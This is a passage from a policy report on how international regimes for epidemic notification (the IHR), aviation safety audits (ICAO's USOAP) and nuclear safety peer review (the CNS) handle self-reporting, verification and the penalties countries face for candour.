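| 5 January | A team in Shanghai has the virus's genome | WHO publishes its first outbreak notice |
| 11–12 January | The Shanghai team publishes the genome on the 11th, and the government shares sequences on the 12th | WHO receives the sequences |
| 20 January | Zhong Nanshan, a leading Chinese doctor, confirms publicly that the virus spreads between people | WHO sends a team on a short visit to Wuhan |
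| 30 January | China has thousands of confirmed cases | WHO declares an international emergency |

The unofficial route worked quickly once there was information to find. WHO learned of the cluster within about a day of the leak, without waiting for a notification. For SARS, 86 days passed between the first known case and the email to Beijing. For COVID-19, the gap was about three weeks if the first patient fell ill on 8 December, the earliest date that a joint study by WHO and Chinese scientists accepted. Other researchers think the virus was already spreading in November.

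People still disagree about how well China met its duties. The government maintains that it informed WHO promptly and openly from 3 January. However, WHO had asked for information on 1 January, and Article 10 allows 24 hours for a first reply. Mike Ryan, who led WHO's emergencies programme, later described the allowance as 24 to 48 hours and said the Chinese authorities had responded at once. China could also arguably have answered "yes" to two of the notification questions by 30 December, when Wuhan officials were worried enough about the cases to send urgent notices to the city's hospitals.

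The more serious dispute is over what officials held back after the first report. Critics point out that authorities acted against doctors who had warned colleagues, and that about a week passed between the first genome sequences and their release. In June 2020 the Associated Press reported, based on internal recordings, that WHO officials had complained privately of getting too little data while WHO praised China in public. Taiwan's email is also disputed. Taiwanese officials argue that its mention of patients in isolation hinted that the disease could spread between people. WHO replies that the email did not state this.

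The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, published its main report in May 2021. The panel credited doctors in Wuhan with spotting the unusual cases quickly, but found the procedures for notification and for declaring an emergency much too slow. It thought that WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January 2020, when WHO's advisers first met, and that many governments then wasted February waiting to see what would happen. The panel had concluded in an earlier report that Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully that January.

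Two of its recommendations would each have made WHO less dependent on what the affected government chose to tell it. One was to let WHO publish information about a possible pandemic at once, without a government's approval. The other was to let WHO send investigators to the site at short notice.

### Delay without concealment

Emily Chan and colleagues, in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (2010), used WHO's public outbreak reports from 1996 to 2009 to measure how long after its estimated start each outbreak was discovered and first reported publicly. Discovery became about 7% more timely each year, and public communication about 6%. The improvement began well before the new IHR came into force in 2007, so much of it probably came from better laboratories and the internet. The study also could not measure the step that the IHR regulates, from a government's assessment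 to its report to WHO.

The Ebola outbreak of 2026 shows how much time a country can lose before that step. The first known suspected patient fell ill on 24 April, according to WHO (2026). On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Ituri, an eastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. Laboratory tests confirmed Ebola on 15 May, and the government declared an outbreak the same day, with 246 suspected cases already recorded. By 20 May WHO thought that the outbreak had probably begun about two months earlier, as Chronicle.lu's *Ebola Likely Circulating in Congo for 2 Months* (2026) reported.

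These events could have happened without a cover-up. The virus was Bundibugyo, a rare species of Ebola, and the standard test at the provincial laboratory missed it in all 20 of the first samples. Other samples had to be sent to the capital. Fighting in Ituri made it harder to send out investigators. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) compared the outbreak with five earlier ones and found that no other had been so large when health officials announced it. Some critics blame cuts in American aid for weakening surveillance, and others blame WHO for waiting for laboratory results before it told the public. The comparison cannot show whether either criticism is right.

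The alert of 5 May also reached WHO before the official notification. When WHO first publicly described the outbreak, it was still following up with the Congolese and Ugandan focal points on that notification. The deaths of four health workers without a diagnosis would arguably have justified two "yes" answers ten days before the laboratory found the virus. By 17 November the epidemic had caused more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to WHO (2026).

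### The penalty for candour

South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus to WHO on 24 November 2021 and announced it publicly the next day. Its scientists had found the variant, later called Omicron, because the country had an unusually good network for reading the genomes of virus samples. On the evening of 25 November, the United Kingdom announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries. On 26 November, the European Union's members agreed on restrictions and the United States announced its own. South Africa's foreign ministry called the restrictions "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

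The bans hit the country that had found the variant, though other countries had it too. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's announcement. A country with weaker laboratories or a less open government could have had just as many cases without losing its flights. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month, by which time Omicron was spreading widely in both.

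The governments that imposed the travel bans had reasons for them. Nobody yet knew how severe the variant was, and even a few days could have helped hospitals prepare. But each government got whatever benefit its own ban brought, while every country bears the risk that the next government with an outbreak will hesitate to report it. South Africa kept publishing its data, so the case shows that reporting can harm a country, but not that the harm deters reporting. The fall in African meningitis reports after Saudi Arabia's vaccine rule is better evidence of deterrence.

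Uganda had a similar experience in 2026. On 15 May, its laboratory found Bundibugyo virus in a patient from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the health ministry confirmed an outbreak the same day. WHO advised every country against travel or trade restrictions, partly because they push people towards unmonitored border crossings. Three days later, the United States barred certain non-citizens who had recently been in Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo or South Sudan (CDC, *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States*, 2026). By 28 May, 15 countries had some form of restriction, according to Cullinan (*Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises*, 2026).

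These rules did more damage than keeping passengers out. Polity's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) reported that KLM, the Dutch airline, cancelled its flights to Uganda's main airport because some countries' rules also applied to its crews. Diana Atwine, the senior official at Uganda's health ministry, said in The Standard's *Uganda slams unfair Ebola air travel restrictions* that "blanket restrictions undermine confidence in countries that report outbreaks openly". The American restrictions were still in place in July, when Uganda had reported only 20 cases and two deaths. Uganda had no new cases after 16 July, and WHO's advisers later commended it for controlling the disease quickly.

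However, South Sudan faced restrictions even though it had reported no cases. A country next to a known outbreak may face restrictions even if it stays silent, so it has less to lose by reporting its cases. The incentive to hide an outbreak is probably strongest for the country where it starts, while nobody else knows about it.

Help did arrive in 2026, but governments could not count on it. Cullinan reports that donors had pledged almost $500 million by 25 May, but that the total had dropped to about $290 million three days later. The United States, which was keeping out many travellers from the affected countries, said it had mobilised more than $112 million for the response. A health minister deciding whether to report a future outbreak would have reason to consider a travel ban more certain than aid.

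### The 2024 amendments

After COVID-19, governments considered more than 300 proposed changes to the IHR, according to *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities in WHO's Western Pacific* (Xiao, Khut and colleagues, 2025). The Assembly adopted a much smaller set on 1 June 2024. The most visible change was a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. WHO declared the 2026 Ebola outbreak an ordinary international emergency, not a pandemic emergency. Each state must also name a National IHR Authority to coordinate how the regulations are carried out at home, while the focal point continues to handle messages to WHO.

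Several smaller changes affect the incentive to report:

| Subject | What changed | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Events that do not clearly require notification (Article 8) | A state "should" keep WHO informed; before, it "may" | Slightly earlier warning |
| A state that refuses WHO's help (Article 10) | WHO "should" share information with other states if the risk is large enough; before, it "may" | Slightly higher chance of exposure |
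| Travel and trade restrictions (Article 43) | An affected state can ask for talks through WHO's Director-General, who may help arrange them | Slightly lower cost of honesty, if the talks succeed |
| Money for health capacities (Article 44 bis) | A new mechanism seeks and coordinates funds, especially for developing countries | More help, if donors pay |
| Carrying out the rules (Article 54 bis) | A new committee of all member states, which must be "non-adversarial, non-punitive" | No new penalty |

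The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most states. For four states that had rejected an earlier set, adopted in 2022, the date was 19 September 2026. Amendments to the IHR bind every party that does not reject them in time, unlike an ordinary treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it. Third World Network (2026) counted 11 rejections and two reservations. The United States, Italy and Israel were among those that rejected the amendments.

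The American government rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline (New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025). The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, notes that the amendments therefore do not bind the United States. President Trump had also ordered the country to leave WHO in January 2025. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, after a year's notice, so a country with some of the world's best disease laboratories is now outside the organisation that receives the reports. The 2005 version of the regulations may still bind the United States, since a state can be a party to them without being a member of WHO, as Liechtenstein and the Holy See are.

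The amendments probably do most to increase help for countries, but they only create a way to seek money, without committing anyone to provide it. The funds are also for building capacity and would not compensate a country for the flights and exports it loses by reporting an outbreak. The amendments change the chance of exposure only slightly. WHO still has to consult a government before acting on an outside report and still needs permission to visit, because governments adopted neither of the powers that the Independent Panel wanted it to have.

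A state that conceals an outbreak still faces no penalty beyond the loss of reputation and whatever other states choose to do. States that report honestly also face nearly the same harm as before. A government that restricts travel must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours and review the measure within three months, as it had to before the 2024 amendments, but WHO can only ask it to reconsider. The amendments had been in force for eight months when Uganda reported its first Ebola case, and 15 countries still imposed restrictions within two weeks.

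## Aviation safety: questionnaires, audits and published scores

Governments report on aviation safety much as they report on epidemic preparedness, by answering a long questionnaire about themselves. In aviation, however, ICAO's auditors determine the official score, and governments' own answers do not count towards it. ICAO publishes the score, and other countries can ban a state's airlines if they distrust its supervision of them.

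### Why weak oversight crosses borders

When an airliner lands abroad, the host country relies on another government's checks. The state that registers the aircraft certifies that it is fit to fly and issues or approves the crew's licences. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, obliges other members to accept these documents if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. South Africa's *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence* quotes the rule.

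An inspector at the destination can look over an aircraft between flights, but cannot check years of maintenance or watch the pilots take their exams. If the home authority neglects these checks, passengers and people on the ground in other countries share the risk. Pilots also take their licences to jobs with foreign airlines. Most countries buy airliners from abroad, so they depend heavily on the manufacturer's government to check the design.

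ICAO does not inspect airlines or airports itself. It audits the government authority that is supposed to inspect them.

### From regular audits to continuous monitoring

ICAO launched its safety audit programme, USOAP, in January 1999, after accidents had risen in the late 1980s and 1990s. It followed a voluntary programme, but its audits were mandatory. They initially covered crew licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. In 2005 ICAO extended them to all its safety standards, including those for airports, air traffic services and accident investigation. It then carried out about 40 audits a year, and every member had to host at least one by the end of 2010.

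Since January 2013 ICAO has used "continuous monitoring", in which it continuously collects information from states and sends teams where it thinks they are most useful. This costs less than auditing every state in turn, but full audits have become much rarer. ICAO carried out 36 from 2022 to 2024, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. By the end of 2024 it had audited 187 of its 193 members, all except Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen.

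### The cycle of self-assessment and audit

A state first describes its aviation sector in a ten-part activity questionnaire, which it should review at least once every 12 months, according to ICAO's *State Aviation Activity Questionnaire (SAAQ)*. The state also fills in compliance checklists showing where its national rules differ from ICAO's standards. The Chicago Convention requires states to tell ICAO about such differences.

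Next, officials complete a self-assessment using the same *protocol questions* as the auditors. The 2022–24 edition had 790 questions. One is whether the authority ensures that airlines train their pilots to use collision avoidance equipment. Officials mark each question "satisfactory", "not satisfactory" or "not applicable", explain their answer and attach evidence. For the collision avoidance question, the guidance tells reviewers to sample airlines' training manuals and records, according to ICAO's *How to Conduct PQ Self-Assessment and Submit/Update Corrective Action Plans (CAPs)* (2024).

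A self-assessment cannot change a state's score on its own. ICAO's *USOAP CMA Online Framework (OLF) and Electronic Filing of Differences (EFOD) System* (2024), a training module for governments, shows the state's answer to each question on the same screen as ICAO's. Officials can edit their own answer but can only view ICAO's. ICAO changes its answer after its experts have examined the evidence in an audit or a validation. The self-assessment still affects the score indirectly, because ICAO uses it to decide which states to visit and what to examine there.

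ICAO does not publish the self-assessments, so officials can admit a weakness without lowering their state's public score. But outsiders therefore cannot compare self-scores with audit results the way researchers have for epidemic preparedness.

ICAO chooses states for audit based on risk indicators, earlier results, past deferrals, the amount of aviation activity and progress in fixing known problems. It also tries to spread its visits fairly across regions. During an audit, the state has to show that it meets each requirement. If the audit team cannot find enough evidence of this, it issues a finding and marks the question "not satisfactory".

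The state must answer each finding with a corrective action plan. ICAO's tracking tool allows 45 days after the final report for the first plan and another 60 days for ICAO's review. One of ICAO's examples concerns an authority that did not act when an airline's reliability data showed that safety was getting worse. Its plan has four steps:

| Step | Progress in the example |
|---|---|
| Attend the airlines' reliability meetings | Complete |
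| Collect and analyse existing reliability reports | Complete |
| Create a process for special checks or restrictions when safety declines | 25% |
| Define the restrictions | Not started |

The authority has done half the steps but gets no credit for them in its score yet. When it finishes, it uploads evidence and waits for ICAO to validate the changes. ICAO can validate new laws and written procedures from its offices, but it usually has to send a team to confirm that inspectors are following them.

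### How ICAO calculates the score

The score is called *effective implementation*, and each applicable question counts equally:

effective implementation (%) = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

Suppose that 40 of the 790 questions do not apply to a country, for example because it builds no aircraft. If ICAO has marked 525 of the remaining 750 as satisfactory, the score is 525 ÷ 750 = 70%. Officials then make changes that they believe fix 30 problems, and mark those questions as satisfactory in their self-assessment. The score stays at 70% until ICAO sends a team to check. The team accepts 24 of the 30 changes, and the score rises to (525 + 24) ÷ 750 = 73.2%.

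The same arithmetic can hide a serious weakness. A country that fails all 15 questions on one subject loses only two points out of 100, even if problems in that area could cause a crash.

ICAO also calculates scores for eight *critical elements*, which are the parts of a working oversight system:

| Critical element | What the state needs | Average, 2014 | Average, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, sites and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
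| 2. Regulations | Detailed national rules based on ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. Organisation | An aviation authority with enough money and staff | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and regular training | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance | Manuals, tools and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks before people and companies may operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
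| 7. Surveillance | Inspections after they have started operating | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolving safety issues | Timely correction of problems, with enforcement if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The first five elements concern what a state has set up, and the last three concern what it does with it.

### Results for 2022–2024

At the end of 2024, the average effective implementation was 68.67%, up from 62.47% ten years earlier. These averages cover the 159 states that had received at least one activity under continuous monitoring.

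Average scores for the first five elements, which cover what states have set up, rose by 9.6 points, while those for the last three rose by about 3.7. Resolving safety issues had the lowest average, at 57.14%, and had improved the least. In West and Central Africa, the average for legislation reached 83%, while the average for resolving safety issues was only 36%. In both of ICAO's regions in the Americas, the averages for the last three elements all fell over the decade. Governments probably find it easier to pass a law or write a manual than to ground an airline that breaks the rules.

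Accident investigation scored lowest of the subjects that ICAO audits, at 56.05%, compared with 82.5% for airworthiness. Fewer than a quarter of states had a properly working investigator training programme, and fewer than half had effective procedures for publishing final reports within 12 months. Only 28% had procedures for sending data on completed investigations to ICAO in its standard format. Other states may therefore never learn about a fault that one state has found.

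States obtained ten postponements in these three years, and ICAO has tightened its rules on them. A state should now ask at least 120 days in advance, and ICAO tells other members about each postponement and the reason for it. ICAO can also respond with a mandatory request for information and then, if appropriate, with its most serious kind of warning.

### Significant safety concerns

ICAO issues a warning called a *significant safety concern* when a state lets the holder of an authorisation, such as an airline, airport or air navigation service, keep using it without meeting minimum requirements. This creates an immediate risk to international aviation.

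The procedure is much faster than the ordinary audit cycle, according to *Discussions on SSC and CAP*, a presentation by Singh, a senior official in ICAO's Asia-Pacific office. Auditors tell the state as soon as they find the problem. An ICAO committee has 15 days to confirm or dismiss it, and the state then has 15 days to respond. If the response does not resolve the concern, ICAO tells all member states. If the problem continues for 90 days, ICAO also posts it on a public web page.

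Singh counted nine unresolved concerns, eight of them in air navigation services. The anonymous examples show why auditors need to look beyond a country's written rules. One country required yearly or half-yearly flight checks of its radio navigation aids, but nobody had calibrated the equipment at two airports since 2019. In another, the authority published landing routes that a foreign airline had designed in 2013 without surveying the area, although the airline had strongly advised a survey after noticing obstacles during test flights that were missing from the data.

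A government can avoid a concern by withdrawing the authorisation before ICAO confirms the problem. This removes the immediate danger, but the authority may be no better at supervising the next airline it approves. ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which contains an expert group's proposals for the 2019 Assembly, recommended closer monitoring of states that resolve concerns in this way.

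### Sanctions by the United States and the European Union

ICAO's member states can ban airlines, though ICAO itself does not. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs one of the two best-known systems. Since 1992 it has assessed whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO's standards. Airlines from a country in Category 1 can apply for new routes to the United States. If the FAA moves the country to Category 2, its airlines can usually keep their existing services but cannot add more, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight codes.

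The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. The European Commission can ban a single airline, or every airline that a particular aviation authority certifies if it distrusts that authority. It considers ICAO's audits, European inspections of foreign aircraft and other evidence. In June 2026 the list completely banned 154 airlines, down from 169 a year earlier, according to Passport News' *Partially Closed Skies* (2026).

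The effects of a poor audit can last for years, as they did in Thailand. After an ICAO audit in early 2015 found serious problems, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO publicly listed a significant safety concern in June 2015, and the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 in December. ICAO removed the listing in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand to Category 1 until 2025.

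States therefore have a much stronger reason to fix their aviation oversight than to follow the International Health Regulations. Some proposals for AI would copy this arrangement by certifying whole jurisdictions. But sanctions also make an unfavourable audit more damaging, which gives a weak authority a reason to delay being audited.

### Pakistan's pilot licences

In May 2020 a Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) Airbus crashed in Karachi, killing 97 of the 99 people on board and one person on the ground. When the aviation minister, Ghulam Sarwar Khan, presented the preliminary findings to parliament in June, he also announced that 262 of the country's 860 active pilots had suspect licences, alleging that other people had taken their exams. The government had begun an inquiry before the crash, after investigators of a 2018 accident noticed that a pilot's test was dated on a public holiday.

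Within days, several other countries grounded Pakistani pilots who worked for their airlines. The EU's aviation safety agency suspended PIA's permission to fly to Europe from 1 July, also citing weaknesses in the airline's safety management. The FAA moved Pakistan to Category 2 the same month. In September ICAO advised Pakistan to stop issuing new licences until it had improved the system, and its significant safety concern about licensing remained in place until January 2022. The EU lifted PIA's suspension in November 2024.

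The minister's figure proved hard to support. In July 2020 Pakistan's regulator told foreign authorities that the licences it had issued were genuine. By early 2021 the government had cancelled 50 licences and suspended 32, fewer than the 262 he had announced.

Pakistan's own inquiry exposed the exam fraud more than 20 years after USOAP began. A visiting team would struggle to detect this kind of fraud, because the records may look complete even when the wrong person took the exam. A domestic investigator with access to duty rosters and exam computers has a better chance.

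Pakistan suffered heavily for the disclosure, as South Africa did when it reported Omicron. But unlike South Africa, which had only found a virus, Pakistan had revealed a failure in its own licensing system, and foreign regulators could hardly ignore possible cheating by airline pilots. Even so, a minister elsewhere who suspects similar fraud might conclude that a quiet investigation is safer for the national airline than a public one.

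### Whether higher scores mean fewer accidents

ICAO has compared fatal accidents before and after USOAP began. It took the lowest accident rate of any year from 1975 to 1999 and calculated how many fatal accidents would have occurred at that rate as traffic grew. The actual number has fallen well below the projection.

This shows that flying became safer, but it is weak evidence of the audits' effect. Accident rates had been falling for decades, so even without audits, the best rate from before 1999 would probably have looked high by 2024. ICAO itself also credits better technology and other safety measures. More importantly, the comparison is worldwide and does not separate states with high scores from those with low ones.

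Comparing countries would be more useful, but a link between scores and accidents would not prove that oversight reduced accidents, because rich countries tend to have newer aircraft and better airports as well as stronger regulators. Fatal accidents are also too rare to judge a small country by.

Suppose a country's airlines make 50,000 flights a year and average one fatal accident per million flights under good oversight, or five under bad oversight. These rates are invented, but they show why it is hard to judge oversight from accident records. Over five years, the country would have about a 29% chance of no fatal accidents under bad oversight and about a 22% chance of at least one under good oversight.

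Researchers could use data on less serious incidents, which are more common. But 55% of states have no accident and incident database fit for proper analysis, and a country that encourages pilots to report problems will record more incidents.

The expert group behind the 2019 proposals judged that the last three critical elements are more closely related to operational safety than the first five. That is plausible, because finding a cracked part takes an inspection, not just a law. If the group is right, the rise in the global average overstates the gain in safety, since most of the rise came from the first five elements. A very low score is still good reason to worry about a country, but the difference between 75% and 80% is probably a poor guide to which country's airlines are safer.

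### The Boeing 737 MAX

The United States has long scored well above the world average in ICAO's audits, so its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 is a useful case for studying which problems the audits can miss even when a country scores well.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

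American law allows the FAA to delegate much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and made it more powerful, but some FAA officials who needed to know did not learn of the change. An international panel of regulators found in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it harder to judge the whole system. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

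USOAP's seventh critical element requires a state to supervise the people who carry out oversight on its behalf. But an audit team can establish that the FAA has rules, trained staff and a system for supervising Boeing's employees without rechecking the safety analysis of an individual piece of software. The available answers to a protocol question also can't record that oversight is satisfactory but too trusting of the manufacturer.

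Under mutual recognition, Indonesia, Ethiopia and many other countries had relied on the mistaken American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and few of them had the engineers to repeat the work. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March, before the FAA did on 13 March. European and Canadian regulators then carried out their own reviews before letting it fly again.

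The American score may still be accurate despite one failure, because effective implementation measures a state's capability, and even a capable regulator can make a terrible decision. But the score cannot show whether a company is telling its regulator the truth.

### ICAO's own criticism and reforms

The expert group found that averaging could hide large gaps in a state's oversight. About 1,000 protocol questions were then in use, and some repeated one another or were based only on recommendations. All counted equally, though a missing document is usually less dangerous than a missing inspection.

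Two years later, the *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* (Jackson, 2021) found that many scores were out of date. For 34% of states, the last USOAP activity had been more than five years earlier, and another 3% had never been audited. ICAO had never assessed 17% of the 36,407 open corrective action plans. States considered 30% of the plans complete, but ICAO had not yet confirmed this. Some governments were frustrated that their scores had not changed after they had done the work. The system depends on outside checks, so when there are too few auditors, honest states don't get credit for their improvements and careless states aren't corrected.

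Jackson also found that the focus on scores could discourage states from accepting audits. A validation mission is more attractive because it re-examines only the questions a state has failed, so it cannot lower the score. After such a mission, South Africa received a preliminary score of 95.12% in 2026, the eighth highest in the world according to African Pilot's *South Africa Ranks 8th Globally on Aviation Safety* (2026). The score may well reflect real improvements, but the mission did not check whether the answers ICAO had already accepted were still correct.

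Such answers often change. In the ten years to 2024, 50 repeat audits raised a state's score, by an average of 20.76 points, and 39 lowered it, by an average of 15.34. ICAO sees the average net gain of 4.94 points as a sign that audits help. But in about 44% of these audits, the previous score was too high for the state's current performance.

ICAO has responded to many of the criticisms:

| Problem | What ICAO changed |
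|---|---|
| Averages hide dangerous gaps | Added separate scores for priority questions and for the last three critical elements |
| Too many questions | Cut the number from about 1,000 to 790 in the 2020 edition |
| Scores go out of date | Introduced shorter, focused audits, and carried out six in 2022–24 |
| Regional staff may help a state and then check its progress, while their office has targets for raising scores | Adopted a written policy on conflicts of interest in 2021; headquarters makes the final decision |
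| Only nine qualified auditors for accident investigation | Had 14 by the end of 2024 |

Funding remains a problem. Jackson rated its instability as the most serious risk to the programme, and ICAO's regular budget still covered only part of the cost in the following years.

ICAO has also revised what the questions test. ASASI (2025), the Australian society of air safety investigators, pointed out that the 84 questions on accident investigation did not require investigators to use any particular method of analysis. An edition that took effect in July 2025 gives more guidance on investigating human and organisational causes and adds questions on how well states manage safety risks in practice.

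Even with better questions, governments may prepare for the audit rather than for the work of overseeing safety. ICAO found that authorities often write their guidance for air navigation inspectors to mirror the protocol questions. This gives the inspectors a document to show auditors, but it often does not tell them what to check or how.

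## Nuclear power plants: national reports reviewed by other governments

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), a government reports every three years on its nuclear power plants, and other governments question it about the report. It can also invite IAEA experts to examine its regulator or one of its plants. A government that supervises its plants badly faces no audit or ban comparable to those in aviation, where other countries can turn away a country's aircraft after it fails an ICAO audit. Japan had gone through both a CNS review and an IAEA expert review before the Fukushima accident of 2011, and a parliamentary inquiry later investigated what its regulator had known.

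### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April, radioactive particles on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 km away. Swedish officials first suspected their own plant, then worked out that the fallout had come from the east and asked Moscow about it. Soviet officials denied knowing of any accident. That evening, almost three days after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences about the accident.

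The IAEA's members adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in September 1986, and it took effect on 27 October. It covers accidents that may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The state concerned must immediately tell the countries that may be affected what happened, where and when, either directly or through the IAEA. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

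A large nuclear accident was already hard to hide, since any downwind country with detectors can find the fallout. If governments were honest whenever honesty paid, the Soviet government would have disclosed the Chernobyl accident at once. It did not, which shows that governments don't always act like a single person calculating their interests. The plant's managers had at first told Moscow that the reactor was intact, and secrecy was routine.

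Governments now sometimes report much smaller events quickly. In August 2009 an earthquake shut down the reactors at Japan's Hamaoka plant. Japan posted its first message on the IAEA's emergency website about two and a half hours later, according to its *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (2010).

But foreign detectors can only pick up an accident that has already happened. They cannot reveal that a sea wall is too low or that a regulator is afraid of the companies it supervises. Governments needed another way to learn about such weaknesses.

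### A treaty without penalties

Government experts drafted the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) at seven meetings between May 1992 and February 1994, according to the IAEA. The treaty took effect in October 1996. It places binding duties on its parties and covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must have a regulator with enough money, staff and authority, and keep it separate from the bodies that promote nuclear energy. Each must also have emergency plans and have the safety of its plants assessed throughout their lives.

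The treaty does not give anyone the power to decide whether a party has met these duties. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* says the treaty is "not designed for controls and sanctions". The preamble calls it an "incentive Convention" and leaves responsibility for safety with the state that has the plant (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Convention on Nuclear Safety Text*). If two governments disagree about what the treaty means, they must consult each other at a meeting.

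The article on old plants leaves much to each government's judgment. A state must urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements to a plant that needs them. If it cannot bring the plant up to standard, it should plan to close it as soon as practically possible. But it may take its energy needs and the economic effects into account, so a government that wants to keep an old reactor running can almost always find a reason to do so.

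Stricter terms would probably have kept some countries out, including some whose reactors worried their neighbours most. Foreign governments also have less influence over a reactor than over an airline, because an airline needs permission to land abroad, while a reactor's operator can sell all its electricity at home. Lithuania stopped buying power from Belarus when a new Belarusian plant near its border started up in 2020, but few countries have even that option.

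### One review cycle

The parties meet in Vienna every three years. The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) gives the timetable, which looked like this in the latest cycle:

| Step | Usual timing | Latest cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Parties elect officers and form country groups | 19 months before the meeting | 5 September 2024 |
| Each party submits its national report | 7½ months before | 1 September 2025 |
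| Other parties send written questions and comments | 4 months before | 15 December 2025 |
| Each party answers the questions it received | 1 month before | 16 March 2026 |
| Governments meet in Vienna | | 13–24 April 2026 |
| The IAEA publishes the national reports, unless a party objects to publishing its own | 90 days after | Late July 2026 |

The nuclear regulator normally writes the national report, with help from the companies it regulates. Contributors to Canada's reports include Bruce Power and Ontario Power Generation, which run nuclear plants. A national report goes through the treaty article by article, covering the law, the regulator, staffing, emergency plans and plant design. It must also explain what the government has done about problems reviewers identified in the previous review.

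Other governments read the report on a secure website and post their questions there. A coordinator sorts the questions by subject and looks for patterns. A rapporteur drafts a *country review report* and circulates it two weeks before the meeting. Neither official can be from a country in the group under review.

In Vienna, the parties split into country groups that mix large nuclear programmes, small ones and countries with no plants at all. A country's turn begins with a short presentation, and its officials then deal with the questions. Canada's regulator gave its presentation on 17 April 2026 and described the country's safety record as excellent. The group then discusses the report and agrees on the final text of its review, which lists:

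- *good practices* and *areas of good performance*, which other countries might copy;
- *challenges*, which are difficult problems the country still has to deal with;
- *suggestions*, which are improvements the group thinks it should make.

A challenge is the closest thing the CNS has to an audit finding. The government must address it in its next report, in front of people who may remember what it promised. But the country under review belongs to the group that reviews it, and in 2026 the groups agreed on every review by consensus. A government could therefore presumably resist a finding it disliked, although the rules allow a review to record disagreement.

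The peer reviewers do not verify the national report. They may include leading nuclear engineers, but they work from a document written by the regulator and the industry, and they do not visit the plants, interview inspectors or ask for internal files. Their questions can expose a contradiction or an omission in the report only if they know enough about the country to suspect one.

### The meeting of April 2026

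The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) gives unusually full figures on who took part:

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Parties to the treaty | 98 |
| Attended the meeting | 87 |
| Attended and gave a presentation | 79 |
| Submitted no national report | 13 |
| Submitted a report late | 11 |
| Asked no written questions | 33 |
| Written questions asked | 5,481 |
| Questions answered on time | 5,246 |
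| Questions answered late | 156 |
| Questions never answered | 79 |
| Good practices | 22 |
| Areas of good performance | 207 |
| Challenges | 164 |
| Suggestions | 57 |

About a quarter of the parties sent their report late (11) or not at all (13). None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, which makes their missing reports less of a safety concern. The late parties included China, which has one of the largest nuclear programmes in the world. Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, did not answer the written questions it received.

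The 65 parties that asked questions sent an average of 84 each and received answers to nearly 99% of them. Few of the self-reporting systems described so far produce that much scrutiny by other governments. However, these figures don't measure whether the answers were useful.

The groups had little time to go further, because seven groups heard 79 presentations in five days, a little more than two per group per day. On average, they identified about two challenges and fewer than one suggestion per country.

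The groups also differed in how they judged countries. In 2024 the parties introduced checklists to help them award good practices and areas of good performance consistently, but in 2026 they noted that methods and results still differed between groups. A country could therefore look better or worse depending on its group. ICAO's scores have many faults, but its auditors ask every government the same questions.

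The public can see only part of the process. The treaty requires the debates to be confidential. At the time of the 2026 meeting, only 12 parties had put their national reports on the IAEA's public website. The rest become public after 90 days unless the government concerned objects. The country reviews go to the other parties, but the public can read one only if the government under review releases it, as Canada has done with several of its own.

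### Who may report on Zaporizhzhia

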